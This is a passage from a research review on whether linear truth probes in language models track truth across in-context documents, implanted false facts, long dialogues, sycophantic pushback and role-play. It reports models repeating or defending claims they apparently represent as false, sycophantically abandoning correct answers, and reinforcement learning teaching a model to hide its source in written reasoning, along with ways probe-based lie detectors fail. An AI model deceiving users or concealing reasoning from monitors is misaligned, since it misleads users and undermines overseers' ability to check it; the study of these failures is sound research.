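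Suppose the only options are "Japanese", which scores 3, and "English", which scores 2. Their probabilities are 73% and 27%. An entropy neuron that doubles the length of the hidden state halves both scores, to 1.5 and 1, and the probabilities become 62% and 38%. "Japanese" is still the more likely answer, but by a smaller margin.

Tighidet and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is" and sorted the answers by whether they copied the prompt, matched the model's stored answer, or did neither. They then held each entropy neuron at its average activation, which removes its response to the particular prompt. In Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, they did this to 12 of the 8,192 neurons in the last layer. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of other neurons.

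In Phi-1.5, only 1.0% of answers changed category, but this was still more than for almost all the random sets. The table shows the share of answers originally classed as stored or neither that switched to copying, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | From stored to copied | From neither to copied |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |
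| Mistral-7B | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |

In Phi-1.5 and Llama, most of the effect came from answers that had matched neither source. Mistral's results better fit the idea that stored and supplied facts compete, but its overall change was larger than that of only 91% of the random sets. The result also depends heavily on the value at which the neurons are held. In Llama, holding them at their median activation changed 0.1% of answers, while holding them at an extremely high activation changed 99.5%. So these neurons seem to reduce copying a little, but they do not determine which source the model uses.

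Rescaling also cannot fully explain the switches, because the models always output the highest-scoring token, and shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which token that is. The switches must come from smaller effects, such as the neurons' remaining direct influence on the scores.

For truth readings, the location of these neurons matters more than their strength. Probes usually read the middle layers, which process each token before the last layer does. An intervention in the last layer can therefore change the predicted next word without changing a probe's score at the current token.

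### Truth vectors with and without a document

Documents also change the middle layers. Adarsh and colleagues measured this change in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The statements came from four collections: fact-checked claims, film plots, corporate lobbying, and general questions with documents that either agree or disagree with what a model has stored.

Each prompt contains a statement and an instruction to answer yes or no. For a true statement, the instruction to answer yes produces the "true" hidden state and the instruction to answer no produces the "false" one. For a false statement, it is the other way round. The truth vector is the difference between the two states at the prompt's last token, just before the answer:

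v = h_true − h_false

Call this vector *v_n* without a document and *v_c* with one. The two measures are

θ = arccos( v_c · v_n / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖) )

relative magnitude = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v_n‖²

For example, if a document changes the vector from (2, 0) to (2, 2), the angle is 45 degrees and the relative magnitude is 8/4 = 2. Because the formula squares the lengths, the distance between the two states grows only by a factor of 1.41, and they remain as far apart as before along the original direction.

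In Llama and Mistral, the angle began to fall at about layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, it began to fall at layers 14 to 16 and was smallest at layers 20 to 25. After that it stayed flat for most datasets, but it rose again in Llama, Mistral and Qwen when the documents contradicted stored knowledge, and also for political claims.

Any added document might turn the vector, so Adarsh and colleagues compared relevant documents with mismatched ones, which were written for other statements. In Llama's last layer, contradicting documents turned the vector 13.0 degrees further than mismatched ones. The difference was 12.5 degrees in Mistral, but only 2.0 in SmolLM and slightly negative in Qwen. Agreeing documents turned Llama's vector 10.3 degrees less than mismatched ones. In the larger models, the angle seems to respond to the conflict and not just to the extra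 text.

The pattern in the magnitudes differs across models. In the last layer, the average relative magnitude in Llama was 1.34 with agreeing documents and 1.20 with contradicting ones, while in SmolLM it was 1.16 and 1.26, respectively. Because these figures use squared distances, even the largest corresponds to an average increase in distance of at most about 16%.

These comparisons cover only statements for which the model followed the instruction in every prompt. With contradicting documents, Llama followed it for 51% of the statements, so the comparisons may leave out the hardest conflicts.

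### What the angle can reveal

A more basic problem is that neither the angle nor the relative magnitude depends on whether the statement is true. If someone mislabelled a true statement as false, both truth vectors would reverse and the two measures would stay the same. The measures describe how a document changes the difference between the model's hidden states when it is told to answer yes and when it is told to answer no. That difference may well include truth, since Adarsh and colleagues' probes could classify the same hidden states as true or false, but it also includes the instruction itself.

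Suppose the first coordinate represents the instruction and the second represents truth. A document that changes the vector from (4, 1) to (4, −1) has completely reversed the truth part, yet the angle is only 28 degrees. This limits what the angle can show about each of the four kinds of change in a probe's reading:

- An offset shift does not show up at all, because it moves both hidden states equally and cancels in the subtraction.
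- A rotation does show up, mixed with any turning specific to individual statements.
- A reassignment would give an angle above 90 degrees if truth dominated the vector. If the instruction dominates, the reversal can hide behind a small angle.
- A proxy reading looks the same as a rotation, because the part that turned may not have been about truth.

A steering test gives better evidence that the average direction matters for the answer. Shifting hidden states along this direction reversed nearly every answer in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, with or without documents. In Qwen, it reversed all answers when the document agreed with stored knowledge, but only 11% of them when it disagreed. The angles were only weakly related to changes in the probability of answering "true" or "false".

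### The Jacobian lens and falsity words

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked more directly for signs that a model represents a false statement in its prompt as false. They wanted a single model that would treat any fact in a special prompt tag as true, so that researchers could test how it behaves under false beliefs. They used about a thousand facts, most of them false, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to follow a tagged fact with articles, textbook passages and other documents that took it for granted. They tested the model on facts outside the training data.

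Sutradhar and Roger read hidden states with the Jacobian lens. The unembedding matrix is designed for hidden states from the last layer, so it often gives poor results on earlier ones. For each layer, the lens fits a matrix that approximates how a change in that layer's hidden state would change the final one. Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix and then applying the unembedding gives a list of words that the state tends to make more likely, including words the model never writes. They counted how many of the top ten tokens were on a list of English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28.

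At the end of the tag, before the user's question, the original Qwen3-8B averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones, while the trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010. Separate models, each fine-tuned on documents about one false fact, averaged 0.006 for their own fact but 0.324 for the other models' facts, so the count falls specifically for the implanted fact.

A low count could also mean that training had rotated the representation away from what the lens reads. Sutradhar and Roger therefore fitted a new lens to each trained model, which is equivalent to refitting a probe. With these lenses, the counts for true and false facts at the end of the tag still differed by at most 0.004, so rotation is an unlikely explanation.

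Another control placed a separate set of false statements either inside the tag or directly in the system prompt. The original model's count was 1.46 inside the tag and 1.74 outside it. The trained models' counts were at most 0.01 inside and 0.31 to 0.34 outside. The tag clearly matters, but training also reduced the count by about 80% outside it, so part of the effect may be a general loss of falsity words. The trained model could still tell real things from invented ones fairly well, with a separation score of 0.842 compared with 0.938 for the original (1 is perfect).

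### Rebuttals

Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether the models would keep endorsing the false fact when challenged. The user asked the model what it knew about the fact and whether the fact was accurate, then objected twice. In 0.6% of conversations (about 2 of 320), the original model endorsed the fact at first and still held it after both objections. The trained model did so in 47%. The rate rose to 55% after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag.

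The 0.6% also counts conversations in which the original model rejected the fact immediately, so it does not show that the model gave in to the rebuttals. The model agreed with false facts more often on other questions. On a set of 80 false facts, it acted on the fact in 30% of its responses, but it did so without mentioning the prompt as its source in only 8%. Together with the falsity words, this suggests that the model often goes along with a claim while representing it as false. The study does not show this for individual responses, because Sutradhar and Roger measured the original model's hidden states during an answer by having it read text that the trained model had written.

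A low count of falsity words also does not prove that the model believes a fact. Before reinforcement learning, the trained model abandoned or rejected the fact in more than half of conversations, although its counts were close to zero. Its counts also did not predict which facts it would hold (correlation 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to hold facts with more falsity words less often, as expected.

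Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reinforcement learning reward covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, so the model may simply have learned not to mention the tag. This makes the written reasoning harder to trust as a measure of belief. The lens is somewhat better evidence because it was not part of the reward and the counts were already low before this training. The method may also work less well on larger models. A 27-billion-parameter version acted on about 90% of the false facts, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt.

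### Changing the definition of truth

A truth probe also depends on researchers' decisions about what counts as true. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is correct in a cartoon but not in the world. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) examined how much such decisions matter. They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with some statements that are neither true nor false labelled as true. The probe's boundary moved more when these statements were about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", than when they were fictional.

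The current version, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, extends the test from 16 models to 21 and counts retractions, which are true statements that the original probe classified as true but the retrained probe did not. Typical retraction rates were below 2% for cities, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word definitions.

Dies and colleagues also put 100 of the fictional or invented statements in the prompt and asked the models whether a true statement was correct. Retractions were now common. For cities, the median rate was 27% after fictional statements and 51% to 53% after invented ones. For word definitions, the rates were 34% and 49% to 67%, respectively. The models may have followed the pattern that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed, in which false text leads a model to expect more false text. But choosing the answer "neither true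 nor false" also counted as a retraction. After a hundred statements about places that do not exist, a model may choose that answer more because it seems to fit the task than because the model has lost knowledge.

The experiment cannot show that the models' representations were stable and only their answers changed, because the probes were never applied to hidden states from the prompts with the added statements. Relabelling changes only the probe, whereas adding text changes the hidden states. A direct comparison would apply the original probe to the true statements after the hundred others. Without it, the low rates show only that the boundary is fairly insensitive to how researchers label borderline cases.

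### When the reading changes as well as the answer

Supplied text seems most likely to change a model's answer, but not its internal representation of the truth, when the model has a strong stored fact and treats the text as a source to follow. The original Qwen3-8B produced falsity words for the claims in its prompt, and an instruction was enough to stop GPT-5.5 and Claude from repeating them. When only the answer changes, a monitor that reads truth from hidden states might flag a claim that the model repeats without objection.

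The reading also changes when a model has been trained to treat the supplied text as knowledge, though the lens shows this only through the absence of certain words. It can change without special training too, when the text gives evidence about something else. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, the researchers moved a premise's hidden state along a truth direction and checked whether a related statement later in the prompt moved the same way. The results suggest that the direction helps carry information from the context into later judgments. A truth reading should work this way when the prompt introduces a person the model has never encountered, since the prompt is then the only evidence.

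A false claim about a well-known fact lies between these cases. Documents that contradict a stored fact rotate the truth vectors of larger models more than irrelevant documents do, so something changes internally, but the angle does not show whether the model now represents the fact as false. To test this, researchers could fit a probe on short prompts, freeze it, and score the stored fact after the false sentence, separating cases in which the model repeats the falsehood from those in which it resists. If the stored fact scored as true in both groups, the prompt would have changed only the answer. If it scored as false only when the model repeated the falsehood, and unrelated facts kept their scores, the prompt would have reassigned the fact from true to false.

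## Truth probes followed through conversations

In a conversation, false claims can appear to come from the model itself. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how this affects the readings of truth probes. They fitted the probes on short prompts, froze them, and applied them at successive turns of several dialogues. Most experiments used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### Questions and readings

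The researchers had a language model draft yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct. They then removed ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the word.

Generic questions should have the same answer in any conversation. Some are about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and others are about the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Topic questions are about the subject of one dialogue. For a dialogue about machine consciousness, one was "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

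The researchers added a question to the end of the conversation, put "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply, and recorded the residual stream at that word. They did this with both answers to get a hidden state for the true answer and one for the false answer, regardless of which the model would have chosen. They fitted the probe, a logistic regression, on 90% of the generic questions.

Lampinen and colleagues kept the probe frozen during the dialogues, but they used the dialogues to help choose its layer. They picked the layer where the probe best classified the remaining generic questions in an empty prompt, after the opposite-day exchange, and after the dialogues they were testing. This favours layers where the probe still classifies generic questions correctly after a dialogue, so the selection could explain some of the stability reported below.

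### The margin score

The margin score summarises how well the probe separates true answers from false ones:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

The scores are the probe's logits, w·h + b. If the true answer to one question scores +3 and the false answer −2, that question contributes 5 to the total. If the true answer to a second question scores −1 and the false answer +2, that question contributes −3. The total is 2, which looks like a weak but correct separation, even though the probe ranked the second question's answers backwards.

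Offset shifts also leave the margin unchanged. If a conversation lowers all four scores by 4, the two contributions are still 5 and −3. A shift that affects only "Yes" or only "No" also cancels if the questions are balanced. Suppose "Yes" is correct for the first question and "No" for the second, and the conversation adds 1 to the score of every "Yes". The contributions become 6 and −4, and the total is still 2. A negative margin therefore means that false answers outscore true ones on balance, but it doesn't show how many questions have reversed.

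### Opposite day

The first experiment was a warm-up that used the three-turn opposite-day script. The user asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model follows the instruction by replying that today is not opposite day. In the next two turns, it states that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

After the first turn, the margin for held-out science questions had shrunk considerably, and over the next two turns it became negative. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers to general factual questions also fell, from 99.0% to 11.8%.

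For the remaining experiments, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe on generic questions, both in an empty prompt and after the opposite-day exchange, to keep it from tracking which reply was appropriate. A direction that tracks the appropriate reply would misclassify about half of these examples, so the regression has to fit a direction that works in both settings.

### The consciousness and chakra dialogues

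The first long dialogue came from a published conversation in which Shanahan and Singler discussed consciousness with a language model. In the second, written by a language model, the assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers changed the assistant's name to Gemma and replayed both dialogues as though Gemma had taken part.

In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same while the margin for topic questions became negative. The table shows how often Gemma itself chose the correct answer.

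| Questions | Empty prompt | After opposite day | After consciousness dialogue | After chakra dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra dialogue is the stronger evidence. Gemma got every chakra question wrong afterwards, whereas it still gave the "correct" answer to more than a third of the consciousness questions. The consciousness labels are also disputable, because the researchers counted denials of having experiences as factual. They included the chakra dialogue partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

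The identity questions are somewhat related to the dialogues, and accuracy on them fell to 63.3% after the assistant had called itself a god. The general science questions are therefore a cleaner control.

The original probe, fitted without the opposite-day examples, gave similar results on both dialogues. Adding those examples made the probe robust to one unusual instruction but did not prevent the reversals.

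### Evidence that the readings follow a role

A replayed conversation could mislead because it contains text the model would never have written. Lampinen and colleagues therefore held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's messages and changing them only where Gemma's replies required it. The margin for topic questions reversed here too. They did this for only one conversation, but the result suggests that the reversal is not limited to replayed scripts.

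In the argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings began to swing from one message to the next after a few turns. The chakra readings could also move back. The researchers added a final turn in which the user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its responses, and the scripted reply criticises the earlier claims. The margin for chakra questions then rose substantially but did not become positive.

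This correction also reduced the margin for generic questions, which the researchers had not expected. Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so the margin shrank without a matching change in behaviour. The researchers suggest that playing a self-critical role might make the model less confident in its next answers, but they did not test this.

Conversations in which the user asks for a story and the model's reply contains it had much less effect than the dialogues. The margins barely changed after a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious. False or fanciful text in the model's own reply is therefore not enough to cause a reversal. However, the stories differed from the dialogues in their claims and format as well as in being marked as fiction. A closer comparison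 would present the same claims once as fiction and once as the assistant's own opinion.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, and they prefer this to saying that the model's knowledge or beliefs have changed. The rapid swings and the similar results for replayed and on-policy dialogues fit this interpretation. However, persona prompts changed truth readings very little in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which scored statements in the user's message rather than the model's own answers.

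### Other layers, models and methods

In Gemma 3 27B, the probe could reliably separate true from false answers only from about layers 24 to 26 onwards. The reversals were present from that depth through the later layers. In every layer where the probe worked, this separation degraded less for generic questions than for topic questions, which partly answers the concern about layer selection.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. Larger models may adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest one may have had trouble following it. With only three sizes from one family, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

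Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba, reproduced the opposite-day result for both truth and ethics, though with more noise. The researchers could not repeat the consciousness test because Qwen answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly in an empty prompt, about the same as guessing. A reversal would have meant little because the model did not separate the answers to begin with. The evidence that dialogues reverse topic questions but not generic ones therefore comes entirely from Gemma models.

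Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a 2022 method that uses no labels and looks for a truth direction that gives "Yes" and "No" consistent, opposite scores on each question. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly in an empty prompt. After a long conversation, these directions were often at or below chance on topic questions, and many also fell below chance on generic ones. High accuracy on short prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction will stay accurate through a long conversation.

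### What the generic questions exclude

An offset shift cannot explain why the topic questions reversed, because it cancels out of the margin and so cannot make it negative. A general rotation of the truth direction is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have disrupted the generic questions too.

A conversation could still rotate the truth direction for a single topic. The model might use a separate direction to distinguish true from false claims about itself, and a conversation could rotate that direction without affecting science questions. Lampinen and colleagues could not detect this because they fitted their probes only on generic questions.

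The results also fit a reassignment of the topic answers, but they fit equally well if the probe tracks the model's preferred answer rather than truth. Gemma still answered 95% of the general questions correctly after each dialogue, so probes for truth and for preferred answers would mostly agree on those questions and disagree on the topic questions, which are the ones that reversed.

The opposite-day examples rule out the possibility that the probe tracks the reply the user expects, but it could still be tracking what the model's character believes. Someone playing opposite day knows the real answer and says the reverse, whereas the chakra enthusiast appears to believe what they say.

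| Question and context | Reply that fits the context | Answer the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Generic question, empty prompt | True | True |
| Generic question, opposite day | False | True |
| Generic question, chakra dialogue | True | True |
| Chakra question, chakra dialogue | False | False |

Lampinen and colleagues fitted the probe on the two situations at the top of the table. A direction that represents what the character believes would classify all of those examples correctly and reverse only on the chakra questions, as the probe did. It would also swing during an argument and move little after a story, since a storyteller need not believe the story. One could say that such a direction represents truth in a way that depends on the role, or that the probe never measured truth. Which description is right depends on whether the model also keeps a separate representation of what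 is actually true, and these experiments do not test for one.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They covered few concepts and studied only a few dialogues, because each dialogue needs its own questions. They took the readings after the answer, so they cannot tell from the readings whether the direction helped produce the answer, although their separate steering test used hidden states from before the answer. Asking the question may also change the role the model is playing. They did not identify the mechanism behind the reversals.

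### Probes that separate truth from its usual companions

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often truth probes track something other than truth. It introduces three tests in which truth conflicts with a feature that normally accompanies it, and applies them to three models, including Gemma 3 27B.

One test, about the character's belief, uses a system prompt that describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not admit it. In a second test, about obeying instructions, the model must give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. In the third, earlier examples and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers make a false answer more probable than the true one, much as the opposite-day script does.

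All eight existing probes that von Klinski and colleagues examined failed at least one of three tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three. This suggests that models carry a signal for truth that is distinct from these proxies. Applying the new probe to the chakra dialogue would be a good test of the proxy explanation. If it still ranked the true answers higher, Lampinen and colleagues' probe had probably been tracking the character's belief or something close to it. If its ranking also reversed, reassignment would become more likely.

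In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to opposite day on Llama-3.3-70B. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements. Probes fitted on ordinary true and false statements had an AUC of only about 0.55 in this setting. They did no better on sycophantic answers, where the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe fitted only on the dishonest-person data had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

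When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all these kinds of data together, it did well on each. So there is a direction that works across the settings, even though a probe fitted on one setting may not find it. However, they tested the joint probe on the same kinds of data used to fit it, so it might not work in a new kind of conversation. Similarly, the opposite-day probe worked on the exchange in its training data but failed on the dialogues.

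The training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant may be partly responsible for the opposite-day reversal. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this training, which rewards truthful answers, ties truth to the behaviour that the model treats as correct. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after chat training. In Llama-70B, probes fitted on ordinary statements had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers before the training and 0.62 after it. This supports the idea that chat training changes how different kinds of falsehood relate to each other, but it does not show that the training caused the reversal.

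### Errors that survive a follow-up question

The dialogues above lead the model into false claims. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) instead followed errors present from the start. A model answered a short factual question, and then the user replied. Tran separated the type of reply (asking again, agreeing or objecting) from any answer the user supplied. The table shows what happened to the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, another Alibaba model, on 200 trivia questions.

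| User's reply | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, gives no answer | 12 | 71 |
| Gives the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Wrong answers were corrected mostly when the user supplied the right one. An objection without an answer turned many right answers wrong but corrected few wrong ones. Most of the right answers that seemed to turn wrong after the user gave the correct one were automatic marking errors. Starting a new chat corrected none of the 81 answers that were still wrong after the first re-ask, so these errors did not depend on the conversation.

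Tran averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of the model's first answer, fitted a logistic regression to predict whether that answer was correct, and then kept this probe fixed. On Qwen2.5-7B, when the user simply asked again and the model stayed wrong, the predicted probability of being correct rose for 79 of the 80 distinct questions, by 0.38 on average, although it should not have risen. It also rose by 0.64 when the model replaced a wrong answer with the user's correct one, and fell by about 0.35 when the user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer.

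Tran concludes that on this model the probe's reading tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. However, the probe was fitted on the same questions, which weakens these figures. It separated the right and wrong first answers perfectly, so the wrong answers started with scores near zero, and almost any later change in the hidden states could only raise those scores.

To avoid this problem, Tran refitted the probe without the questions it would score. The rise had appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset before this check, but it held up in only two of the six models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rise after the user asked again was still 0.32, and no probe trained on shuffled labels matched it. Llama-3-8B showed a rise of 0.20 after Tran cut off text that the model had generated past the end of its answer. The average change was close to zero in Qwen2-7B and negative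 in Mistral-7B and Phi-4. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was negative when the user asked again and positive when the user agreed.

The persistence finding is also exploratory. Tran preregistered two other hypotheses, and neither met its criterion. One was that, after misleading persuasion, the frozen probe would predict correctness better than the model's stated confidence would.

### Persistence or an offset

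Even on Qwen2.5-7B, the results could come from a probe that tracks correctness but reads higher at the second turn, rather than from persistence. As expected of a correctness probe, the reading rose most when the model replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, and fell when the model abandoned a correct answer. The reading also rose when the model kept a wrong answer, which correctness would not explain but an upward offset at the second turn would. The same offset would add to the rise for corrected answers and partly hide the fall for abandoned correct ones.

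Some evidence suggests that readings change most between the first and second turns of a conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) followed probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity over ten turns in eight models. The wellbeing reading fell by 0.63 standard deviations between turns 1 and 10, but by only 0.17 between turns 2 and 10. The impulsivity reading rose by 0.64 over the whole conversation, but by only 0.14 after turn 2. The probes could still separate the opposite extremes of each concept at later turns in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and concept.

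An offset cannot explain everything that Tran found, because an offset alone leaves AUC unchanged. The AUC of the held-out probe on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.848 to 0.649 after the user objected and supplied a wrong answer. That drop followed pressure from the user, so the AUC after a plain re-ask would be more informative about the errors that persisted without pressure.

The persistence reading is at least plausible, because other work links repeated behaviour to stable hidden states. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently behaviours such as hallucination carried over from one part of a conversation to the next, and how similar consecutive hidden states were. The two measures were strongly correlated across three model families and six datasets. A model that repeats an error may therefore be staying in a similar internal state, though the correlation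 doesn't show that the state causes the repetition.

Tran reports that *Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions* (Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger, 2026) studied two language models working together through dialogue. When one model asserted something, the other's linear representation of whether it was true could shift. In a shared task, a partner's statement may be the best evidence available, so the shift can be sensible updating rather than a failure of the probe.

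Lampinen and colleagues' design would help settle the question about persistence. Tran scored only the model's answer, so any offset at the second turn affects the result. Scoring the correct answer in the same position and subtracting its score would remove the offset. If the wrong answer's score still rose relative to the correct answer's after a plain re-ask, an offset could not explain the rise.

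## Role-play tests: changed representation or misleading probe

A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun goes round the Earth. A truth probe's reading of that claim could follow either the default belief, which is what the ordinary assistant says when it has no reason to lie, or the persona belief, which is what the character would accept. The two beliefs agree on most claims, so ordinary test questions don't show which one the probe follows. Two studies from 2026 separate them by using characters who are wrong about the world. Both found that truth readings mostly stayed stable under role-play, which seems to conflict with the dialogues of Lampinen and colleagues, where the readings reversed.

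### Fifteen characters from the past

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black studied ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 statements that are false today but that the persona would have accepted. One of Darwin's statements was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The model also wrote 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. If a probe's reading depends only on truth, it should be similar for both sets.

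The researchers created the personas in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways:

- a system prompt that described the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, which never gave the name
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains the model on a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then on the character's reflections about itself

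With the system prompt, Llama answered all questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character. With 32 biographical examples, it did so about half the time, nearly always for famous people and never for some obscure ones.

The truth probes were logistic regressions fitted on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements. The researchers put each test statement in a user message and read the hidden state at its last token.

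### A scale from false to true

Raw scores from two probes are not comparable, because each probe has its own units. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore convert a raw score *s* to

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

where *F* is the average score of statements known to be false and *T* the average for statements known to be true. The average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. If *F* is −4 and *T* is 6, a statement that scores −2 gets 0.2. If training raises its raw score to 0 while *F* and *T* stay the same, it gets 0.4, and the calibrated lift is +0.2.

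Recalculating *F* and *T* for each model removes any offset or stretching that affects all statements, but it does not correct for rotation. The researchers therefore also refitted the probe after any training that changed the model's weights. At layer 56 of Llama, the cosine similarity between the old and new truth directions was 0.82 after fine-tuning on in-character answers and 0.40 after Open Character Training.

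How a shift is measured can affect the result more than the shift itself. After Open Character Training, the falsehoods Llama accepted moved towards "true" relative to those it rejected. This difference was only 0.04 with the original probe and its original *F* and *T*, 0.39 with the same direction but *F* and *T* recalculated on the trained model, and 0.20 with a fully refitted probe.

A frozen probe can still work after fine-tuning. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. The direction's AUC on unseen statements was between 0.94 and 1.00.

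### How a persona can affect the readings without reversing them

System prompts and biographical examples changed what the models said but had little overall effect on the truth readings. However, they lowered the scores of accepted falsehoods less than those of rejected ones. The researchers measured this as

gap = change for accepted falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.86 with a system prompt and +0.46 with 32 examples, and it was positive for all 15 personas.

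Both findings can hold because a positive gap doesn't require any score to rise. Suppose both kinds of falsehood start at −5, and a persona prompt lowers accepted ones to −6 and rejected ones to −6.86. The gap is +0.86, yet both have moved away from "true". This gap is in raw units, and if the average true and false statements were 20 units apart, it would be only 0.04 on the calibrated scale. Qwen's calibrated gaps are similarly small, at 0.033 for both methods, and are positive for only 9 of the 15 personas with a system prompt and 12 with examples.

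Much of the gap may also depend little on the particular person. At layer 30 of Llama, the right person's biography produced a gap of +0.88, other people's biographies produced +0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced about +0.35. But on Qwen, only the right biography produced a positive gap.

Another weakness of the Llama control is that the researchers fitted the probe on plain text but applied it to chat-formatted text. In that format, the probe ranked true statements above false ones with an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The control therefore used a layer where the probe may not have measured truth. The gaps of +0.86 and +0.46 don't have this problem.

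One result suggests that the truth probe was not simply tracking the persona's opinions. A separate probe distinguished falsehoods the persona accepted from those it rejected with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). But the accepted falsehoods were largely outdated theories, while the rejected ones included invented events, so the second probe may have detected the type of claim rather than the persona's view of it.

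### Training that changes more than the voice

For contrast, Sturgeon and colleagues tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave much more broadly. After this training, 6% of Llama's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, and the cosine similarity between its new and original truth directions was about 0.58 (an angle of roughly 55 degrees).

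The researchers also ran two behavioural tests alongside the probes. In each, they wrote a false claim into the model's own reply. They then either challenged the claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on it. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Training | Calibrated lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
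| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on in-character answers made the model play the persona convincingly, but when challenged it gave up most of the falsehoods the persona would have accepted, often while staying in character. It defended 64.9% of the truths the persona would have accepted. After training, the falsehoods averaged 0.43 on the calibrated scale, compared with 0.86 for the truths. The falsehoods had started at about 0.38, probably because outdated theories sound more plausible than the false statements used to set the scale's zero point.

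The table makes the comparison with emergent misalignment look more direct than it is. The lift of +0.28 is the average for only two of the 13 categories of statement (denial of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible). Averaged over all 13, the lift is about 0.11, similar to that of Open Character Training, and for ordinary facts it is 0.01. The behavioural rates, however, cover all 13 categories and were high even for ordinary facts. The misaligned model therefore defended many claims whose readings had hardly moved, which looks more like general stubbornness than changed beliefs about each claim.

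The lift persisted with the original probe frozen. For denial of atrocities, it was 0.48 with the frozen probe, compared with 0.29 with a refitted one. The hidden states had therefore moved along the old truth direction as well as rotating.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 other trained models, whose hidden beliefs could be verified in their written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but all of them did much worse on these 13. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appear in such reasoning. A probe that works on prompted role-play may therefore fail on a model trained to hold a different belief.

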